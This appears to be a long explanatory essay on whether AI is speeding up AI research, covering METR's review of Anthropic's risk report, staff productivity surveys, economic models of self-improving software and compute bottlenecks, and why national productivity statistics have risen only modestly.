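Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* gives other figures from the same announcement, though no outside auditor had checked them. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

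By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). This share does not measure the speed of development, because AI could write 90% of the code even if the company produced no more code than before.

Benzinga (2026) reports that in its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster overall, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because models were reaching the top of the scale on its most concrete tests.

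*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of the report was less reassuring. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true overall figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Both "less than two" and "about two" describe that number correctly, but give readers different impressions. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

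Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling in the rate of progress as a warning threshold. The threshold has two conditions, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and it must be plausible that AI, rather than more computing or other inputs, caused the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions.

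METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Some of the disagreement may come from using different baselines. The policy compares today's progress with past progress, while Benzinga's summary of the August report compares it with what it would be today without AI. On METR's figures, the first ratio is about 2 and the second about 1.7. Progress could therefore have doubled since the earlier period even if AI alone did not double it.

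In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. The same month, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index could be wrong if they misclassify who led a task. The work Claude leads may also account for much more or less than 26% of the progress.

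On 26 October, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing in which American companies must describe their plans to investors before they sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

Cotra reported in early November that the filing said Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that the latest version says the company has now crossed it, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic has not said how it will respond, only that it is evaluating the implications. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so the filing's claim is more credible than a blog post. But the claim and METR's result presumably rely on much of the same internal data, so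 one does not independently confirm the other. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of the speed-up.

### Are staff really 12 times as productive?

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. Those who used its best internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

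Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this to mean that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

Uplift, or how many times as much a researcher gets done with AI as without it, is hard to estimate partly because people use AI for work they would never have done by hand. Suppose a researcher finishes work in a 40-hour week that would have taken 480 hours without AI. If 440 of those 480 hours would have gone to extra experiments that are only as useful as 40 hours of her normal work, she has done the equivalent of 80 hours of normal work, a twofold gain. If she honestly reported a 12-fold gain in a survey, she would be counting the time saved and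 not the value of the results.

METR had already criticised one such survey of employees in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the survey offered little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer choices and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence about what the models could not do.

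A randomised trial that METR published in 2025 showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. They thought AI had made them about 1.25 times as fast when it had made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5.

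An error of that size would still leave a reported 12-fold gain at about eightfold, so misjudging time cannot explain the whole gap between the gains Anthropic's employees report and the company's twofold speed-up. Low-value extra work could explain more of it. Researchers may also have to wait for computing power even when they can write code instantly, which would limit how much their speed helps the company.

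The trial is a poor guide to what AI can do now, because the programmers used tools from early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses later data on newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took about 4% less. Both margins of error included no change.

METR suspected that these estimates were too low. Some programmers would not take part if they had to work without AI, and others held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. Leaving out the people and tasks that benefit most from AI makes its average effect look smaller. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so such trials may be least reliable when the effect is largest.

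### Can AI do the research by itself?

AI can help a researcher more easily than it can replace one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using an OpenAI model, had much the same outcome.

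Two cases are too few to estimate how often AI would succeed, and Anthropic's newest internal models may do better, but the result fits what Anthropic's researchers told METR. AI can take over much of the programming and run many experiments, while people still have to choose worthwhile questions and judge whether the answers are sound. An agent that does the engineering well can save its users a lot of time even if it would write a poor paper on its own.

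OpenAI made a similar claim about its own systems. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct the work and still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements, which no outside group has examined the way METR examined Anthropic's.

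The intern also needs a lot of supervision. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI next aims to build an AI researcher that can advance the field itself, with a target date of March 2028.

OpenAI has since published a measure that other companies could copy. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, OpenAI showed in November how its models' perplexity had improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI proposed using it to track the pace of AI progress and called on other developers to publish the same data. If they did so for the same text, outsiders could see whether progress was speeding up across the industry or mainly at Anthropic. But the measure would miss most of the gains from reinforcement learning.

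## Could AI research feed on itself?

Anthropic's pace could hold steady at its new, faster rate, or each gain could bring the next one sooner. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the second possibility in 1965, when he argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good and reply that the explosion might not follow. Even if machines did all AI research, progress could slow because the remaining ideas were harder to find, or because research ran short of something that better machines could not supply. They therefore ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if developers added no people or chips, a condition they call self-sustaining acceleration. This is a stricter standard than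 "recursive self-improvement", which some writers apply to any technology that helps improve itself.

### How a loop speeds up or dies out

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by its algorithmic efficiency, and let R be the amount of research going on. A simple model of progress is:

growth rate of A = k × R / A^(1/r)

Here k is a constant, and r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the research multiplies efficiency by about 2.3, and if r is 0.7, by about 1.6. Charles Jones proposed the same equation in the 1990s, with 1 − φ in place of 1/r.

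With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays constant and growth slows as A rises. If AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it, then R rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. For r = 1.2 this factor is about 0.89, so progress accelerates. For r = 0.7 it is about 1.35, so progress slows even though AI does all the research. The table shows how long several doublings would take if the first took one month.

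| Doublings of efficiency | Months if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 53 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 1,097 | 20 | 8.3 |

With r = 1.2, growth is hyperbolic and any number of doublings would fit into just over nine months. Software can't improve without limit, so r would have to fall eventually. With r = 0.7, the first few doublings would still come quickly, but the twentieth would arrive after 91 years.

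The real effect is probably smaller, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for this by changing the factor to 2^(p × (1/r − 1)), where p is smaller if extra researchers add less. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is still r = 1. If p is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last when r is 1.2, and 1.16 times as long when r is 0.7.

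### How large is r?

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for five kinds of software. The chess estimate comes from Stockfish, a free program whose developers test every proposed change. Erdil and colleagues used its playing strength to calculate how much less computing each version needed to play equally well, and measured research by the number of tests per day.

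| Software | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (how few attempts a program needs) | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

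Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1, and that estimate has an especially weak basis. Erdil and colleagues started from another paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. They combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and concluded that the algorithms had also doubled in efficiency every two years.

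Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of progress. Each of the other four estimates rests on a single average rate of improvement and a count of the people who had published on the subject. With so little data, those four estimates depend heavily on what the researchers assumed beforehand. Erdil and colleagues also warn that they may have measured the wrong input. If more computing power for experiments produced some of the gains, counting authors overstates how much the researchers contributed.

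Estimates of r also depend on the method. A common shortcut is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research. For chess, this gives r = 2.4, which implies rapid acceleration. The fuller analysis of the same data gives 0.83, which implies a gradual slowdown.

Later work relies on much the same evidence. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation affects the economy, takes its typical figure of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues and lets the underlying number vary about tenfold. Davidson and Houlden also draw heavily on this group's estimates. After adjusting them for limited computing and for AI researchers that become cleverer as well as more numerous, they put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The agreement on a figure slightly above 1 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent. The five fields in the table also do not include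 language modelling.

Davidson and Houlden used their range to simulate an AI company that replaces every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They estimated a probability of about 60% that better software alone would then produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten. Much of the first result comes from the initial jump rather than the feedback loop. In their median case, software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, this would produce four years of progress in one year even if r were exactly 1 and progress never accelerated further. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

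### Experiments need chips as well as ideas

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI made researchers ten times as fast while the number of chips stayed the same, new ideas might just wait to be tested. How much research would speed up depends on how easily a company can replace experiments with thought, for example by planning each test more carefully or learning more from a small one. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). At σ = 0, labour and computing are useful only in fixed proportions. The higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other.

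The table shows how much total research effort would rise if labour grew and computing did not. It uses the standard formula for combining two inputs, with equal weight on labour and computing.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time | 1 time | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |

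If σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers can raise research effort only so far. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. When computing gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that can easily replace researchers with computing should shift strongly towards computing.

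The study's two models gave contradictory answers. The basic model suggested that labour and computing were strong substitutes, which would let AI research feed on itself without more chips. The second model allowed for the growing amount of computing needed for experiments on leading AI models, and it suggested that labour could barely substitute for computing at all (σ was about zero). The change makes sense, because a company with ten times as many chips can run no more full-size experiments than before if each now needs ten times the computing. But the data on research computing and wages were poor, and the study can't show which model is right.

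There are ways around the problem. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers expensive experiments and the months it takes to train a new model from scratch. According to a LessWrong summary of the paper, better algorithms have made experiments and training runs cheaper in the past. If efficiency doubles, a company can train a model of the same quality in six weeks instead of three months. It can't also use that gain to make the model better, so shortening training leaves less progress to feed the loop.

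An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper describes a harder version of the problem. Many past improvements in algorithms worked well only in large models. If that remains true, a company's AI could discover excellent methods that bring little benefit until the company has more chips. But researchers may have found such methods because they were building ever larger models. A company short of chips would look for methods that work at a small scale, as university laboratories already do.

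### Work that only people can do

The loop can start before AI can do everything. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains an earlier model, published by Davidson in 2023, in which AI at first does perhaps 1% of the work of building its successor, then 5%, then 50%, so each stage is faster than the one before. In this model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in only about three years.

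In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the general conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. They stressed that a few essential tasks that resist automation can hold back everything else, however cheap the automated tasks become. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how tight this limit would be for research. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing, research effort can reach at most this multiple of what people would do alone:

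1 / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

In this formula, σ describes how easily extra work on one research task makes up for too little work on another, and it has to be below 1. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the limit is a tenfold speedup when σ is close to zero, as in Amdahl's law, and a hundredfold speedup when σ is 0.5. AI could therefore speed up research greatly while people still did a tenth of the tasks, but the gains would stop at that limit unless AI took over more of them.

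### Cotra's argument for tenfold faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra used METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled to estimate that its researchers are working about ten times faster.

AI progress comes partly from training compute, whose growth did not speed up, so Cotra attributes the whole increase in pace to software. If software had supplied half of the earlier progress, it would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If it had supplied two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 times because both the doubling and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

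Next, she assumes that labour and computing are about equally important in finding better software, and that σ is 1. The pace of software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up 4–9 times to make software progress 2–3 times faster. This step is very sensitive to the weight on labour, as the table shows.

| Weight of labour in software research | Labour speed-up needed for software to go 2 times as fast | For software to go 3 times as fast |
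|---|---|---|
| One-third | 8 times | 27 times |
| One-half | 4 times | 9 times |
| Two-thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Suppose r is 1, and software efficiency and research effort both used to triple each year. For software to improve at twice that pace, or ninefold a year, research effort would have to grow ninefold a year too. If hiring and new chips still supplied a factor of three, AI would have to supply another factor of three every year. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, the gain in labour has probably reached about tenfold, meaning that researchers do everything ten times as fast. This is worth more than having ten times as many colleagues.

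She notes that this estimate agrees surprisingly well with the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is little support for the estimate, because the staff reports are very weak evidence and other reasonable weights would have given gains of anywhere from about three to 27 times, even before the last step.

If σ were zero, no increase in labour could have doubled Anthropic's progress without faster growth in computing. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up, either labour can partly replace experiments or AI has made experiments more efficient. That counts against the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, at least so far. Chips could still become the limiting factor as labour gets faster.

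### From ten times faster to superintelligence?

Cotra then considers what would happen if the speed-up compounded. Better models would make researchers faster still, and faster researchers would produce better models. She writes that this simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" this result. "Naively" is an important qualification, because the extrapolation needs several things to be true at once:

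- Each new model has to raise researchers' speed by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.
- Neither chips nor the work that only people can do may become a tight limit.
- The gains METR measured on well-specified tests have to carry over to less tidy parts of AI research, such as choosing which questions to pursue.

thezvi reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This supports the second condition, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the public report was "missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

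Small changes in the rate of acceleration can also greatly change when something happens, as thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In the simple model above, lowering r from 1.2 to 1.1 would lengthen the time to infinite growth from about nine months to sixteen, and at r = 1 growth would never become infinite. No one knows r accurately enough to choose between these cases.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

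Cunningham and colleagues, writing seven weeks before METR's report came out, tried to measure the loop more directly. Some of them work at METR, as Cotra does. They dropped the assumption that doubling software efficiency doubles research, and multiplied three quantities instead:

1. **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year, so they put this at 1. It plays the same role as r.
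2. **The effect of efficiency on ability.** In Epoch AI's data, doubling effective compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 4.5 points.
3. **The effect of ability on research.** This is how much research effort rises for each extra ECI point, and it is the least certain of the three.

For acceleration to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency has to at least double research effort. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this test, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

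Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that did not clearly speed up programmers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. Each further doubling would take about 35% longer than the last, much as in the r = 0.7 case above.

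The 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. That gain is also in people's productivity, and people are only one input to research. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from hardly helping to helping a great deal, so the latest models may add much more per point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

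Their threshold is also uncertain. They set the return to research at 1 by dividing one growth rate by another, the same shortcut that gave a misleading result for chess. They also list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so the loop would already be strong enough at 9%. But if true productivity had only doubled over the 16 points, the gain would be 4.4% per point, which is below the threshold on either estimate.

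A second method in their paper starts from company spending. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much those researchers contribute. By older estimates, one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 16–35% more copies of the AI. Even at the top of that range, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI before each point added 15% to research effort. No company has published the share it spends on this. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting level.

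AI improved more slowly on real tasks at OpenAI than benchmarks had predicted, according to Ramez Naam's data. If higher scores bring little extra useful work, each ECI point adds little to research and the feedback loop is weak. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest a stronger loop, though the two companies may use AI differently.

### Why progress might speed up and then stall

AI could also accelerate progress for a while and then run out of things it can improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half of the computing. If AI makes the first stage ten times as efficient, training needs 55% of the original computing, so it is about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Even if the first stage needed no computing, training would be only twice as efficient until AI also improved the second stage.

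A METR experiment gives some evidence of such a limit. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results came from a single run, so they may not be typical, but they are consistent with AI quickly finding the easy improvements and leaving the harder ones to people.

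AI might also get much better at the narrow set of skills AI research needs without improving as much at other work. These skills are easier to train because computers can check the results. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in such narrow skills than in all skills at once. A narrow system could still discover general methods, such as a way for models to learn from much less data, and these would help with everything else.

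Money could also strengthen the loop. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to build better AI. This takes longer than improving software, because companies have to build data centres and find the power for them. They can also face local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Does METR's result change the calculation?

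METR's result makes a strong loop more likely, because it is evidence from outside the company that AI really has sped up research. But a doubled pace does not show that the loop can sustain itself. Suppose people and chips alone would improve software at a steady rate, and each gain in software speeds up research enough to produce another 0.56 of that gain, as the 9% estimate implies. The extra gains form a series, 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² and so on, which adds up to about 2.3. Software would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help and then stay at that pace. (Growth in training compute would also make the AI researchers better and push the figure higher.)

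Cotra's own numbers are compatible with such a loop. If labour is ten times as fast and has a weight of one-half, total research effort is about 3.2 times as high. Anthropic's latest internal models are at least 16 ECI points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so research effort rose by at most 7.5% per point on average. The loop would be above the 15% threshold only if most of the gain came with the last seven points or so. That is possible, since AI's help seems to have grown quickly in the past year. The gains that staff reported doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and Anthropic's best model in October. If research effort really doubled too, the loop would be above the threshold only if the newer model was less than about 4.5 points ahead.

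The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much research effort the next ECI point adds. A company could measure this by randomly assigning research projects to an older or a newer model, with the same staff time and number of chips, and comparing how much each project improved algorithmic efficiency. Comparing models one point apart would require a very large trial, because projects vary so much that a 15% difference is easy to miss. For models five points apart, the threshold would be roughly a doubling, which is much easier to detect. Repeating the trial with each new generation would show whether the gain was rising towards the threshold or levelling off.

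In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) also argue for experiments, because the existing data are weak and the models may have the wrong form. A reader replied that studying what still stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its inability to keep learning on the job, would be more useful. As a cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. They also want companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, since the threshold depends on it. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of this growth rate.

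## Why has the economy not sped up as much as AI?

American productivity has grown faster in the 2020s than in the 2010s, but the increase is small compared with the improvement in AI. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. At the newer rate, output per hour doubles in 32 years instead of 47, while the time horizons of leading AI models have recently doubled about every four months.

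### How much of the pickup comes from AI?

AI has probably had little effect on productivity so far. Its effect still looks small to Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, that the recent pickup in productivity growth likely has causes older than generative AI. The faster average growth does begin in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out.

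U.S. productivity has risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, which would fit the arrival of ChatGPT. But when Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) compared industries in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, they found that a small set of them accounts for most of the gain. Although industries that use AI more have tended to grow faster, differences in AI use explain little of the overall shift.

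An effect of a few tenths of a percentage point would be hard to see anyway. The Bureau first put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 1.4%, then revised it to 2.1%. That 0.7-point revision is larger than the yearly boost most economists expect from AI.

Other rich countries show less sign of a pickup. Output per hour in Australia grew 2.2% a year from 1990 to 2005 and 0.9% a year from 2005 to 2025, according to RMIT's *Are we living through an era of extraordinary technological progress* (2025). Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP* reports that economists at the Royal Bank of Canada think AI has so far made no net difference to Canada's GDP.

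The Canadian case also shows why heavy spending on AI may add little to GDP. Canadian firms' purchases of computer equipment rose 28% in the first half of 2026, but about 75% of it came from abroad. If a firm buys $100 million of servers and $75 million of that goes to foreign suppliers, statisticians add $100 million for investment and subtract $75 million for imports, so GDP rises by only $25 million. American data centres also use many imported chips and servers. Axios notes that the national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists have to infer its contribution. The spending that does count towards GDP is evidence that firms are building data centres, but it doesn't show that the data centres have made anyone more productive.

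### Forecasts from the same formula

Two well-known forecasts from 2024 differ by a factor of at least seven. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel calculated 0.7 points. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that both used the same formula with different inputs. The formula essentially multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. If AI saves 15% on tasks that make up 5% of GDP, productivity rises by 0.75% in total, or under 0.1% a year over a decade. If it saves 28% on a quarter of GDP, the total is 7%.

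| Forecast | What it measures | Added growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity | under 0.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Total factor productivity | 0.7 |
| Most private-sector economists | Output per hour | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Output per hour | 1.0 to 1.2 |

The last two rows come from economists at the bank BMO, who point out that Anthropic has an interest in optimistic figures. Anthropic had put the gain at 1.8 percentage points a few months earlier. Even the gain it now estimates would only return American productivity growth to its late-1990s pace.

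These forecasts estimate how much cheaper AI makes a given set of tasks. They leave out new products and faster research, so none of them describes transformative AI. They may be right about the next few years and still be a poor guide to what happens if AI keeps improving.

### Many users, little use

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that pace, about six points a year, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031. The survey may be noisy, since *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) gives about 17% for March.

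Large companies are well ahead in adopting AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year before. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Some firms may have started too recently to see a result, and others may spend as much on AI as they save. Competition can also push firms to pass their savings on to customers, which helps the economy without raising profits. The 37% figure also doesn't show whether the effect is growing at firms that already had one.

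Most workers still use AI little or not at all. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup poll from late 2025 in which 50% of American workers had used AI at work, but only 13% used it daily. If a fifth of all workers used AI for a tenth of their hours and got 30% more done in those hours, output per hour across the economy would rise by 0.6% (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3). Spread over three years, that is 0.2% a year, in the middle of the range that most private-sector economists expect.

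### The electric motor and the factory

The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach half until about 1920.

Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electric power. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. Many owners at first replaced only the engine with an electric motor, which saved some fuel but left the rest of the factory unchanged. The larger gain came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without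 stopping the rest. This redesign required new factories, and owners did not want to scrap old ones that still worked. Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, and David found that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the jump.

The economist Joël Blit made a similar point about the internet to Global News. Barnes & Noble used the internet to track stock and help customers find books on its shelves, while Amazon built a different kind of bookshop around it. Most firms that use AI today probably resemble Barnes & Noble. Still, the change need not take forty years, because firms adopting AI have to retrain staff and change routines but seldom have to tear down buildings.

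### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the productivity J-curve. This happens because statisticians count the cost of training staff and redesigning work but mostly do not count the result as an asset.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. The firm moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, and output falls to $9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten are building something of value. If the redesign later lets all 100 employees produce $12 million, measured productivity rises 33% from the low point. The real improvement over the old way of working is 20%, and part of that is a return on the earlier investment.

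Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that hidden investment of this kind, related to computers and software, had made the official level of American total factor productivity nearly 16% too low by the end of 2017. A newer study of five advanced economies, *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026), finds that official figures may understate American growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year, with much smaller effects in Europe and Japan. If so, some of the faster growth since 2019 could be a delayed return on software that firms bought in the 2010s, which would fit the Federal Reserve paper's argument that the causes of the faster growth predate generative AI.

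The J-curve is a reasonable explanation of weak productivity figures, but it cannot show that a boom is coming, because firms that invest wisely and firms that waste their money both look unproductive at first. Baily and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity growth eventually, but they list over-investment among the risks.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, built a wider argument on this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large changes, but over decades. They treat inventing better AI methods, making useful products, and adoption by people and firms as separate steps. Each step has its own speed, and a better model directly speeds up only the first.

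They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. One of their examples is a tool from the hospital software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed about two-thirds of cases. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to test new systems for a long time before relying on them.

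Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that AI spreads faster than earlier technologies because people can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employer or a regulator. They also argued that AI can transform AI research inside a few companies long before the rest of the economy adopts it.

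The adoption figures partly support both sides. Half of American workers had tried AI at work within about three years of ChatGPT's release, while electricity took far longer to supply half of factory power. But most of those workers used AI less than daily. The reply's second point is stronger, because Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace of AI progress while the national statistics barely moved. Slow diffusion is therefore poor evidence that AI itself will improve slowly, though it is much better evidence of how soon most people will notice a difference in their incomes.

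### More code, but not much more software

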